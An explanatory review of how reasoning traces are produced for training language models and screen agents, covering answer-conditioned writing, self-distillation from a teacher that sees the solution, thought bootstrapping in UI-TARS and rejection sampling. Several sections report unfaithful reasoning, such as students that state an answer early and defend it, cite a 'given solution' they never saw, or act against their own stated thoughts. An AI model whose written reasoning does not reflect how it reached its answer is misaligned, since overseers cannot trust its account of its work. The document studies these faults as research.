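The initial loss of accuracy came mostly from one benchmark, We-Math, which fell from 74.8% to 34.3%, while the other seven fell by 1.7 points on average. On video questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 53.4% to 58.8%, though the fine-tuned model's traces were just as short. The original model often repeated the same check until it ran out of space, so shorter reasoning was partly an improvement. Nguyen and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on blind traces, so it is unclear how much of the new style came from showing the writer the answer.

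### Whether the students become less faithful

If a student states an answer early in its trace, the reasoning that follows might have no effect on its final answer. The trace would then be unfaithful as well as unhelpful. Lower accuracy alone doesn't show this, since a student's answers can depend entirely on its reasoning and still be wrong because the reasoning is bad.

Liu and colleagues devised a measure called Necessity that bears on the question. It compares the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, p_orig, with the probability of the same answer when an instruction tells the model not to reason, p_nec:

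Necessity = (log p_orig − log p_nec) / −(log p_orig + log p_nec)

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the reasoning and 0.01 without it, the score is about 0.96. If both probabilities are 0.9, the score is 0 because the reasoning made no difference.

The post-hoc model described earlier is a fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, with versions trained for three tasks, such as counting working days between dates, on 5,000 examples each. The measured necessity of its reasoning fell as training went on, but the prompt still contained the answer during the measurement, so the model could copy it. A student of answer-conditioned traces has no answer to copy, so this experiment doesn't tell us whether its reasoning would also become unnecessary.

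The students' mistakes are a more relevant clue. When the answer-conditioned student of Lee and colleagues got a MATH-500 problem wrong, it had stated its final answer in the first fifth of the trace 74.2% of the time, compared with 44.7% when it was right. We would see this pattern if the student guessed early and then defended the guess. But there were only 62 wrong answers, and they probably came from harder problems. Stating an answer early also doesn't prove that the later reasoning had no influence, because the student may have tested its guess and failed to find the error. Measuring Necessity in the blind and answer-conditioned students, with no answer in either prompt, would test the suspicion directly.

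## Teachers that know the answer and score the student

The harmful traces in the previous experiments came from writers that could see the answer. In a newer method, the student writes its own trace without the answer, and a teacher that has the solution scores the trace token by token. None of the teacher's writing enters the training data. But the student can still learn the same fault if the teacher gives higher scores to steps that make sense only to someone who has the solution.

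### One training step

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call this method on-policy self-distillation. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself, and "self" means that the teacher is a copy of the same model. The copy stays as it was before training, so its only initial advantage is the extra material in its prompt. One step runs as follows:

1. The student receives the question Q and writes a trace R, stopping after at most 1,024 tokens.
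2. The teacher receives Q, a reference solution C, and an instruction to understand the solution and then solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. The procedure places the student's trace after this prompt.
3. At every position in the trace, both models assign a probability to each possible next token, given the same preceding words.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

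The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over the trace:

L(θ) = average over Q, C and R of (1/|R|) · Σ_t KL( p_0(· | Q, C, R before t) ‖ p_θ(· | Q, R before t) )

Here p_θ is the student, p_0 is the frozen teacher and |R| is the length of the trace in tokens. Unlike STaR, the method also learns from failed attempts, and it can encourage one token of a trace while discouraging another. Zhao and colleagues expected the method to work because explaining a given solution, which they call "rationalization" and regard as a strength, should be easier than finding one.

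The earlier factoring problem shows how the fault could persist. Suppose the student has written "A natural candidate is" and gives 101 a probability of 1%. The teacher has 101 in its prompt and gives it 80%. This token adds 0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.01) ≈ 3.5 nats to the loss, and the student can reduce that loss by naming 101 without a reason.

Zhao and colleagues cap each token's contribution to the loss because they found that stylistic words otherwise contributed more than mathematical ones. A cap of 0.05, which later replications use, removes the direct pull towards 101, since a term at the cap no longer changes with the student's probability. But the capped loss is no longer lowest when the two models agree. If the teacher gives two words 50% each and the student gives them 30% and 70%, the capped sum is 0.05 + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.7) ≈ −0.12, compared with 0 for a perfect match. The cap could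 therefore train a student to put most of its probability on one word where the teacher's is spread over several.

### The first gains

Zhao and colleagues' method matched or beat reinforcement learning on competition mathematics while generating far fewer tokens. Reinforcement learning used several attempts per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long, and within 100 steps more than half of its batches taught the model nothing because their rewards did not vary enough. Robert and Qader (2026), in their critical review of the field, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, report that Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.9% on AIME 2025 at its best checkpoint and 41.1% at the end of training.

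Other groups have also found gains. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) reran the method on three Qwen3 models in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, and all of them improved on three competitions. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 45.0%. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of privileged information for agents on three benchmarks. The best kinds outperformed matched reinforcement learning, though fixed information could encourage overfitting on small datasets.

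### Losses on unseen mathematics

Kim and colleagues had already shown in a fine-tuning experiment that solution-guided traces can do harm. They found that scoring by a teacher that knows the answer could do similar damage. They trained models on about 14,000 mathematics problems with SDPO, a close relative of the method, and tested them on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 40.7% of its initial score of about 55%, while reinforcement learning on the same problems raised the score to 56.0%. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B lost 45.9% of its score and Qwen3-8B lost 12.1%. Giving the teacher only the final write-up of a solution reduced the damage, but the students still ended below their starting point.

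The teacher's scores differed most from the student's at words of doubt, with a divergence at "Hmm" up to 6.8 times the average, which suggests a cause. A model that can see the solution is unlikely to write "Hmm", so the loss trains the student not to write it either. GPT-5.4 counted 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per response before training, 24.4 after reinforcement learning and 9.2 after self-distillation.

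One AIME problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The self-distilled model derived that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and those in the top row to 8. It then left out the second condition, counted 10 × 10 × 10 possibilities and answered 1,000. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept checking for missed constraints and reached the correct answer, 45. One pair of responses is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a confident style can lead a model to a wrong answer.

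The same training can help when the test resembles the training data. SDPO improved accuracy and shortened responses on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of problem. Kim and colleagues also varied the number of mathematics training problems from 1 to 512. With 128 or fewer, the student quickly scored well on those problems with responses up to eight times shorter, but the smaller the set, the more its scores on AIME and MATH-500 fell. This fits the overfitting argument better than most of the fine-tuning evidence, because the student improved on familiar problems and got worse on unseen ones in the same runs.

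Updating the teacher along with the student made the problem worse, because a more confident student became the teacher and trained the next student to be even more confident.

### References to a solution the student never saw

Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, found more direct evidence that students can learn dependence on the solution from the teacher's scores. Some of their trained students' responses on AIME 2025 mentioned "the given solution", even though the students received only the question. The students had never trained on the teacher's writing, so they presumably learned the phrase from the probabilities of a teacher that had been given the solution. The paper does not report how often this happened.

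They also compared how well the teacher and its student solved problems. The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the figures below give the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

| What the teacher saw besides the question | Teacher, 725 training problems | Student, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (student untrained) | 76.4% | 66% |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
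| Solution split into subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

Du and colleagues studied a teacher that had a private diagram of the solution's steps. To see what it was encouraging, they let it continue the student's text from points of strong disagreement. Within 16 tokens, its continuations contained 507 explicit references to the diagram and 64 recognisable attempts at correction. About 3% of the tokens accounted for over half of the total disagreement, so these points matter a great deal to training. However, the student does not train on the continuations, so the counts show what the teacher tended to write next, not how much of it the student learned.

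### Replacing the solution

Ichihara and colleagues tested whether students learn from the teacher's solution by giving the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and telling it that the example was not a hint. In all nine comparisons across models and competitions, the student trained this way did about as well as one whose teacher had the matching solution, or better. Qwen3-8B reached 55.8% on AIME 2024, against 45.0% with the matching solution. The content of the example still mattered somewhat, because physics solutions lowered accuracy and sent many responses into endless repetition.

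The other controls are harder to interpret. Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 collapsed from 23.2% to 1.2% when the teacher saw no solution, and was 18.7% when the teacher saw only the final answer. But a teacher and student with identical weights and prompts agree on every token, so the student should have nothing to learn. The collapse therefore probably came from small differences between the prompts or from unstable training, and the same instability may have affected the answer-only result.

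Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, ran similar controls on five models from two families. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across four sets of competition problems.

| What the teacher saw besides the question | Student attempts of up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
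| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Giving the teacher only the answer did the most harm, but this isn't evidence that students learn to depend on the answer. Wrong answers had about the same effect as right ones, so the students weren't learning the answers themselves. Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.0% before training, 39.9% with a teacher that saw correct whole-number answers, and 40.8% and 42.2% with two kinds of wrong answer. OLMo-3-7B-Think lost between 4 and 7 points whether the answers were right or wrong.

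The strength of the teacher's signal did not predict the result either. Giving the teacher only the answer barely changed its probabilities, as Xiang and colleagues had also found, yet students taught this way did worst. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions with bare answers and with more abstract help, such as the name of a strategy. The best choice depended on the student's size and the task, and the initial divergence did not predict it.

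### The teacher's thinking mode

Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. In their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, Zhao and colleagues turned it on for the teacher and off for the student, so the teacher had an advantage besides the solution. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models in this way and tested them with thinking mode on. The average score rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher had the solution, and to 55.4% when it didn't. When teacher and student both used thinking mode, the average fell to 50.7%.

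Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the same pattern on five sets of competition problems. When thinking was on for the teacher and off for the student, a teacher that saw only the problem produced better students by the end of training than the informed teacher did, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the 8-billion one. They call this "reasoning arbitrage", because the student seems to gain from behaviour that the same model already shows in its other mode. Results are less consistent when the teacher and student use the same mode. Ichihara and colleagues found large gains for Qwen3-8B with thinking off for both, while Li and colleagues found none on average and Qiu and Agarwal found none that lasted.

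### Solving a problem and marking an attempt

Qiu and Agarwal also examined whether the solution makes the teacher a better judge of the student's work. Seeing the solution raised the teacher's accuracy from 0% to 58.6% on 35 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed to solve in 12 attempts. But across the three model sizes, reviewers judged only 45.7% of the newly correct responses to be self-contained, and a third closely reproduced the supplied text. The solution also helped the teacher recover from a student's mistake, raising its success rate by at least 22.5 points.

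The teacher also read the beginnings of traces and judged whether each was correct so far. Even with the solution, it flagged at most 25.5% of those that contained an error, and the two larger models flagged fewer with the solution than without it. The teacher could apparently get back to the right answer by following the solution, without noticing where the student had gone wrong.

This weakness also appeared in the scores. In most settings, the size of the teacher's disagreement with a trace was little better than chance at telling wrong traces from right ones. This test is coarse, since a teacher that does poorly on it might still give useful guidance at a few important tokens.

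A further experiment suggests that the solution does contain something useful. Purified OPSD, a variant of the method, adds a teacher that sees the solution but not the problem. Whatever that teacher favours probably comes from the solution's wording, so the procedure discounts it. With thinking on for both teacher and student, this version finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting model, while the standard version finished 1.9 to 3.6 points below it. A teacher without the solution would have taught the student nothing in this setting, so the gain must depend on the solution in some way.

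### Answers, captions and visual cues

*VC-OPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of extra information for the teacher on questions about images: the recorded answer, the reasoning that leads to it, a general caption of the image, and a "visual cue". To produce the cue, a larger model describes what matters in the image for the question but leaves out the answer. For a stacked bar chart, it might write that one segment runs from 2 to 3. The student could in principle read this from the image, but it would have to work out the answer.

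The scores are averages over six tests of mathematics and science with images, for students of three sizes in billions of parameters.

| Extra information for the teacher | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student untrained) | 43.5 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
| Reasoning | 45.5 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| Answer | 47.2 | 60.6 | 61.0 |
| Caption | 45.9 | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| Visual cue | 48.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 |

Teachers that saw the answer solved over 97% of the training questions, while those that saw a cue solved 73% to 82%. The teachers that saw a cue still produced the best students at every size, so, as in mathematics, the teacher that solves the most problems is not always the best at teaching. But the advantage over showing the bare answer was only 0.9 to 2.4 points, and students of teachers that saw the answer still improved on their starting models.

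Part of that improvement probably doesn't come from the extra information. Every teacher was first trained with reinforcement learning on the training questions, so it was already stronger than its student, and the comparison doesn't include a teacher trained this way but given no extra information. About three-quarters of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain with visual cues came from two versions of one test, MathVerse. This model initially scored below the 2-billion-parameter one on the version that puts the whole question in the image, so training may have fixed a particular weakness instead of improving its reasoning in general.

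### What the August 2026 review considers settled

Robert and Qader reviewed the work on mathematics up to August 2026 and treat three conclusions as established:

- Privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when in use.
- Reference solutions are therefore among the least transferable kinds.
- Average accuracy can hide a loss of variety in a model's reasoning.

They illustrate the last point with a Qwen3-8B model whose single-attempt accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.4% while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

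The first conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Ichihara and colleagues found that showing the teacher the solution to an unrelated problem worked as well as showing it the matching solution, even though the student never saw the unrelated solution and could not reconstruct it. In the image experiments, students also improved when their teachers were shown the answer. It seems sensible to give the teacher information that the student can recover, but this doesn't explain how the rest of the teacher's prompt affects the scores.

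According to the review, researchers disagree about which tokens deserve the most weight, and whether self-distillation makes a model forget more of its earlier abilities than reinforcement learning does. No one had yet compared answers, full reasoning, plans, marking criteria and feedback in one experiment where the teacher is a copy of the student. Robert and Qader advise against using the method in production without safeguards.

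They also warn that much of the evidence comes from very small tests. An AIME test has 30 questions, so each question is worth more than three percentage points, and two runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15 points. Some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. Qwen models can improve when the training signal is random, but Llama and OLMo models did not show this effect.

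By this standard, the ten-point drop that Du and colleagues found with full solutions is a difference of three questions and could be partly noise. The loss of about 22 points in Kim and colleagues' main run is harder to dismiss as noise, because they averaged 16 attempts per question and an OLMo model also ended below its starting point. The warning about model families applies more to the gains, because the first experiments, the rerun by Ichihara and colleagues and the image experiments all used Qwen models.

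## Thought bootstrapping, or sampling until a trace reaches the right answer

In every method so far that went wrong, a model had the answer in its prompt while it wrote or scored a trace. Thought bootstrapping uses the recorded answer only after the traces are written, to decide which ones to keep. The model writing a trace has to produce its own answer, so it can't reason backwards from the recorded one. But it can still reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and on hard items it may never reach it at all.

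### The procedure in UI-TARS

Qin and colleagues used the method in January 2025 as the second stage of annotating thoughts for UI-TARS. For step n of a recording, it runs as follows:

1. An early checkpoint of UI-TARS, meaning a version saved during its development, receives the instruction, the earlier steps and the current screenshot. It does not receive the recorded action.
2. The checkpoint writes a thought and then chooses an action.
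3. It repeats this up to a maximum number of tries.
4. The pipeline compares each chosen action with the recorded one and selects a pair that matches.

In symbols, with hats marking what the checkpoint produces:

(t̂_i, â_i) = UI-TARS_early(instruction, (o_1, t_1, a_1), …, (o_{n−1}, t_{n−1}, a_{n−1}), o_n), for i = 1, …, max-try

Select a pair (t̂_i, â_i) for which â_i = a_n

In the first stage, a_n was part of the prompt. Here it appears only in the test.

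Take the GIMP task, where the picture has to become 800 pixels wide without losing any of its content. The checkpoint sees the open Image menu and might make these four attempts:

| Attempt | Thought, in short | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrower canvas makes a narrower picture | Clicks Canvas Size | Rejected |
| 2 | Cropping and a smaller canvas would lose part of the picture, and Print Size only affects paper, which leaves Scale Image | Clicks Scale Image | Accepted |
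| 3 | This menu is for changing images, and Scale Image is in it | Clicks Scale Image | Accepted |
| 4 | The same reasoning as attempt 2 | Moves down to Scale Image with the arrow keys | Rejected |

The first attempt shows the advantage of bootstrapping over explaining a known click. The checkpoint chose the wrong entry because of its mistaken idea about canvases, so the pipeline discarded the thought. A writer that knew the click could have used much the same idea to explain choosing Scale Image. The third attempt passes even though its thought would support any entry in the menu. The fourth has a good thought and a good action, but it fails because the person in the recording used the mouse.

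A working pipeline also needs a rule for what counts as a match. Two clicks on the same menu entry rarely have identical coordinates, so the rule must allow some tolerance, such as accepting any point inside the entry. If the tolerance is too wide, a click on the neighbouring Print Size entry would also pass.

Qin and colleagues don't give the maximum number of tries or explain what happens when every try fails. Because they added thoughts to every recording, steps where every try failed presumably kept the thoughts written from the known action. The training data also included the original recordings without thoughts.

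### Other methods called bootstrapping

In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues use "bootstrapping" for the whole loop in which a model trains on its own traces and then writes better ones. Thought bootstrapping resembles only the part of STaR where the model works without a hint. The model makes several attempts instead of one, with no hinted retry or repeated rounds of training.

UI-TARS also has a separate procedure called "online trace bootstrapping", in which the agent carries out new tasks on hundreds of virtual PCs. These tasks have no recorded correct actions to match, so the traces are filtered in other ways. Simple rules remove traces with obvious faults, such as repeated actions that change nothing on the screen, and a vision-language model scores the rest. People review some of the traces and cut each one off where it goes wrong. The agent trains on what remains and then attempts more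 tasks. This procedure produces new behaviour, whereas thought bootstrapping adds reasoning to behaviour that people have already recorded.

Rejection sampling means drawing many samples and discarding those that fail a test. Its use in language-model training derives partly from expert iteration, which Zelikman and colleagues name as an inspiration for STaR. In expert iteration, an "apprentice" plays against itself, learns from a slower "expert", and then takes the expert's place. STaR replaces the expert with a check of the final answer. By 2024, many developers were building mathematics datasets by sampling several solutions to each question from a strong model and removing those with wrong answers. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, call training on such data "rejection tuning". They note that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, but they don't explore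 the problem further.

### Whether the thought causes the action

Qin and colleagues say that selecting a thought that leads to the correct action ensures that the reasoning "aligns causally" with the action. This is partly right. When a model explains a recorded click, its thought cannot have influenced the click, because a person had already made it. In thought bootstrapping, the model writes the thought before it acts, so the thought can influence the action.

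However, the checkpoint might have clicked Scale Image whatever reasoning it wrote first. The experiments by Wan, Jia and Li suggested that a model can argue towards its own first guess. Choosing the pairs that match the recording doesn't change how the checkpoint produced them.

A causal test would keep the screen and history the same, replace the thought, and check whether the action changes. *ReflAct* (2025) describes such a test in the simulated household AlfWorld, using Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can. Without a thought, the model gave a high probability to heating the apple but left some for other actions. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, while a poor one could shift it away from them. Across 134 tasks, the average entropy of the next action was 1.23 for an agent that wrote no thoughts and 0.30 for one that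 did. Thoughts can therefore strongly affect actions, but these results don't show how often they did in the pairs selected for UI-TARS.

A thought can fully determine the action without giving a reason for it. If the checkpoint writes "I will click Scale Image", the click will almost certainly follow, but a student will learn nothing about how to choose the entry. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026) raises the same concern about phone agents, which may sample a correct action along with a plausible rationale that isn't based on what is on the screen.

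Zhu and colleagues also found evidence that a correct action doesn't prove good reasoning. They trained a model to read a conversation, write reasoning and then write a person's next reply, and rewarded it only for how closely the reply matched the real one. Predictions made with its traces as examples won only 38.4% of comparisons against predictions made with ordinary explanations of known replies. They used reinforcement learning, which can change how a model reasons much more than selecting from its samples does, so thought bootstrapping may not have this problem to the same extent.

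In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often the thoughts of phone agents, including the finished UI-TARS, agreed with their actions. A second model read each thought together with the screen and the history, and predicted the action the thought implied. Dong and colleagues compared this implied action and the agent's real action with the recorded one. On AITZ, a dataset of phone tasks, UI-TARS took the recorded action more often than its thoughts implied it. They suggest that the agent had learned shortcuts from screens to actions and partly ignored its own reasoning.

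We can't attribute this mismatch to thought bootstrapping, because UI-TARS also trained on thoughts written from known actions and on recordings with no thoughts. Training on recordings with no thoughts may well encourage an agent to act without using its reasoning. The measurement also has a weakness, because the second model could see the screen and might find the right action even when the thought didn't help.

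The opposite mismatch, in which the thought implies the recorded action but the agent does something else, was more common in 14 of the 18 combinations of six models and three datasets. A thought bootstrapping pipeline that checks only the action will reject a sound thought followed by a misplaced click.

The answer may also leak through the checkpoint's earlier training, though Qin and colleagues don't say what data that included. If it included the same recordings, the checkpoint might have memorised some of the clicks, and removing them from the prompt would not fully hide the answer. If it included thoughts from the first annotation stage, the checkpoint might also have learned their style. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiments, models trained on answer-conditioned traces tended to state an answer early even when they weren't given one. A developer could avoid the problem of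 memorised clicks by splitting the recordings in two, training a separate checkpoint on each half, and using each checkpoint to write thoughts for the half it wasn't trained on.

### How many accepted traces are sound

Accepted traces are samples from the posterior, so they include lucky guesses as well as sound reasoning. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, c the probability that a sound attempt reaches the recorded answer, and g the probability that a muddled one does. Then

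share of accepted traces that are sound = s·c / [s·c + (1 − s)·g]

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and 95% of those reach the right answer. Of 1,000 attempts, 200 are sound and 190 of these are accepted. If the 800 muddled attempts choose among four options at random, 200 of them are accepted too, so only 49% of the 390 accepted traces are sound. If only 1% of the muddled attempts reach the right answer, eight of them are accepted, and 96% of the accepted traces are sound.

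The proportions are much worse on an item that the model rarely understands:

| Chance that a muddled attempt is right | Sound share of accepted traces, if 20% of attempts are sound | Sound share of accepted traces, if 1% of attempts are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (two options) | 32% | 2% |
| 25% (four options) | 49% | 4% |
| 1% | 96% | 49% |

More tries don't raise these shares, because every accepted trace for an item has the same chance of being lucky. They do produce accepted traces for more of the hard items, where that chance is highest. If an item has four options and 1% of attempts are sound, a single try succeeds about 26% of the time. Eight tries would produce an accepted trace for 91% of such items, but only 4% of those traces would be sound. A high yield on hard multiple-choice questions can therefore come mostly from lucky guesses.

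Lucky answers can be more common than random guessing would produce. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so random guessing gets 20% right, but Zelikman and colleagues point out that simple rules, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, reach about 30% without any reasoning. Some of the faulty traces they describe only commented on the topic, or claimed that the question implied the answer without explaining how. They warn that yes-or-no decisions produce many poor traces.

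A screen agent is more likely to guess some actions correctly than others. It can easily guess that it should scroll down, since there are few directions to choose from, but it's much less likely to type the right email address by luck. Checking the agent's action against the recorded one is therefore a stronger test of its reasoning for some steps than for others, even within one task.

At the other extreme, a correct answer may be almost impossible to match. Zhu and colleagues consider rejection sampling infeasible for conversation because a model would hardly ever write the same reply as a particular person. Rejection sampling works best when the answer is hard to guess but follows from the question, as in a mathematics problem with a numerical result.

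### Yield and cost

If each try reaches the recorded answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

yield = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per try | Yield with 8 tries | Yield with 32 tries | Tries needed for a 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 4 |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 45 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 2,302 |

The formula applies to a single item, and using a dataset's average success rate in it overestimates how many items will get a trace. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of the items and never on the other half. The formula gives 81% for the average rate of 5% and 32 tries, but 32 tries per item will yield traces for only 48% of the items.

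A pipeline can save work by stopping at the first match, but each accepted trace still takes 1/p tries on average, where p is the chance that a single try matches. That is two tries when p is 50%, 20 when it is 5% and 1,000 when it is 0.1%. Explaining a known action takes only one call. The public recordings used for UI-TARS contain about 1.4 million steps, so eight tries at each would require more than 11 million thoughts, and the model would have to process screenshots for each one.

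Recordings with a thought at every step are scarce for long tasks. If the pipeline finds a thought for 90% of steps, only about 35% of ten-step recordings will be complete. The rest are still usable, but their histories will have gaps unless another method fills them.

### The tilt towards easy items

Rejection sampling also shifts the dataset toward easy items. Suppose half of the items have a success rate of 50% and the other half 5%, and the model tries each item eight times. If the pipeline keeps every correct trace, it will keep an average of 4 traces per easy item and 0.4 per hard one, so 91% of the training set will come from easy items. Keeping at most one trace per item reduces that share to 75%, and raising the number of tries to 32 as well reduces it to 55%.

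Tong and colleagues found a severe case in MetaMathQA, a set of synthetic solutions to mathematics problems. Part of the set was built by sampling answers to the original questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems that people have graded into five levels of difficulty. The hardest level was the largest in MATH, but it contributed only 10.5% of the responses in this part of MetaMathQA. Rejection sampling had found no correct response for 51.1% of the problems at that level.

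One remedy is to make more tries at the harder problems. In one version, the model samples until every problem has 40 correct responses. In another, the target rises with difficulty, up to 192 for the hardest problems, while every easy problem still gets at least one response. A problem's difficulty is measured by how often the model fails it. A cap on the number of tries prevents endless sampling on an impossible problem.

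Each version produced about 590,000 examples. Models trained on them did better on average across six mathematics benchmarks than models trained on an equally large set from ordinary rejection sampling. This suggests that the tilt is harmful, at least in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the responses could solve over 90% of a sample of MATH problems at least once in 100 tries, so extra sampling had a good chance of working. It may be less likely to work for recordings of specialised software, where a model can fail in the same way every time.

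*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler schedule. Its model tries every problem twice, then makes ten more tries at each unsolved problem, and 100 more at each one that remains. A problem with a 50% success rate per try takes between four and five tries on average. One with a 5% rate takes about 65 and is almost always solved. One with a 0.1% rate takes about 111 and still goes unsolved nine times out of ten.

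Sampling at a higher temperature can also produce correct answers that the model would otherwise miss, but in STaR it led to worse models. When the task was addition, the written working gradually became meaningless, even though the pipeline kept only examples with correct totals.

When no sample reaches the right answer, the model needs extra information. STaR gives it the answer. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent part of the solution when the agent struggles with a whole task. One model describes what each action in a successful recording achieved, another summarises the essential steps, and the agent tries again with this summary as guidance. The agent must still find the right buttons, but it no longer has to come up with the plan.

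*The Next Screenshot Knows* limits such help to individual steps. A teacher sees the next screenshot, and the student does not. The method trains the student on the teacher's reasoning only at steps where the student fails and the teacher reaches the recorded action. The paper argues that the reason for an action often becomes visible only on a later screen. If so, a model that writes its reasoning without seeing later screens might match the recorded action many times without being able to give the real reason for it.

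The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) adds another source of reasoning. Annotators said their thoughts aloud while working on their own computers, and the system aligned the recorded speech with their clicks. This can supply reasons for steps that no model could reproduce, but it takes people's time and captures only what they think to say. The initial training data for UI-TARS-2 also included everything used for the first UI-TARS, so the thoughts in that data still came from several sources.

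### Experiments with blind sampling

Qin and colleagues did not measure what thought bootstrapping contributed to UI-TARS. In their closest experiment, they trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer both with and without thoughts, and used the prompt to switch between the two. On three benchmarks that resembled the training data, writing thoughts slightly lowered the success rate with a single sample but raised it with 16 or 64. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks that had no counterpart in the training data, thoughts helped even with one sample.

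This experiment shows when thoughts are useful to the finished agent. Measuring the effect of bootstrapping would require at least two agents trained on thoughts for the same steps, one with bootstrapped thoughts and the other with thoughts written from the known actions. The results with 16 and 64 samples still offer some indirect support for the method, because they suggest that writing thoughts makes an agent's attempts varied enough for one to reach the right action.

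Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PAL-UI*, applied the same matching test to an agent that can look back at earlier screenshots. They started with recordings from AndroidControl, a dataset of phone tasks. At each step, a stronger teacher model reviewed a summary of the progress so far, proposed several actions, rated its confidence in each, and fetched an old screenshot if it needed one. It then chose an action, and the pipeline discarded the example if that action differed from the one the person took in the recording. The final set contained about 8,600 steps, half of which included a look back. Because the teacher tended to fetch very recent screenshots, Liu and colleagues gave more weight to examples in which it fetched older ones.

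Asking the teacher to consider several actions before choosing one should make a bare guess less likely. However, the student trained on a rewritten version of the teacher's responses. Another model, Qwen3-32B, combined the responses from all the stages, including the one that chose the action, into a single explanation. The teacher chose the action blind, but Qwen3-32B could see that choice when it wrote the explanation, so it might leave out a rejected option or make a hesitant choice seem obvious.

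PAL-UI's results don't show whether matching helped, because Liu and colleagues did not train a version on examples that failed the matching test, or on explanations of the recorded actions. The 7-billion-parameter agent completed 57.8% of steps correctly on AndroidControl, compared with 47.1% for the model it started from. Giving the starting model summaries of the history, without further training, raised its score to 54.6%, so most of the gain did not need the new training data.

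*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* also tested selection when comparing blind and answer-conditioned traces, though not for screen agents. Peng and colleagues trained students on single blind attempts, and also had the teacher respond three times to each request and choose its best response. The table gives the students' scores on ArenaHard.

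| Training traces | Qwen3-Max-Preview as teacher | Kimi2.5 as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer-conditioned traces | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| One blind attempt | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Best of three blind attempts | 46.7 | 39.2 |

Selecting from three attempts added about 1.5 points with either teacher, and the selected blind traces beat the answer-conditioned ones by 2.7 and 3.8 points. The result is more credible because it held for both teachers, but the differences are small.

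Selection also differed from thought bootstrapping, because open-ended requests have no single correct answer to match, so the teacher chose the response it judged best. Unlike a matching test, a judge can reject a badly argued response with an acceptable conclusion, but it can also favour a response for its style. The blind attempts also included their own answers, so the students may have learned from better answers as well as better reasoning. A method that shows the writer the answer but has it plan an abstract outline before writing did better than blind sampling in this test, scoring 48.2 and 39.6.

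## Filtering traces that do not support their final answers

Thought bootstrapping accepts any trace whose answer or action matches the recorded one, including lucky guesses. A pipeline can reject some of these by also checking whether the reasoning supports the answer.

### Three checks

The simplest filter is an answer check, which compares the trace's final answer with the ground truth. A support check cuts the trace off before its answer and tests whether a fresh reader, either a person or another model, reaches the ground truth from what remains. A validity check requires every step to be correct and to follow from the question or the earlier steps.

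Suppose a shop takes 20% off a £50 coat and then another 10% off the reduced price. The options for the final price are A (£30), B (£35), C (£40) and D (£36), and the recorded answer is D.

| Trace | Answer check | Support check | Validity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The discounts add up to 30%, which is £15, so the coat costs £35. The answer is D." | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "A second discount always counts for two points less than it says. The discounts therefore take off 28%, which is £14, and the coat costs £36. The answer is D." | Pass | Pass | Fail |
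| "Taking 20% off £50 leaves £40, and taking 10% off £40 leaves £36. The answer is D." | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The reasoning in the trace that adds the percentages leads to B, but its final answer is D. A reader who follows the two-point rule gets the right price, but only because the earlier discount happens to be 20%. After a 50% discount, a further 10% discount takes only 5% off the original price, which is five points less than its nominal value instead of two.

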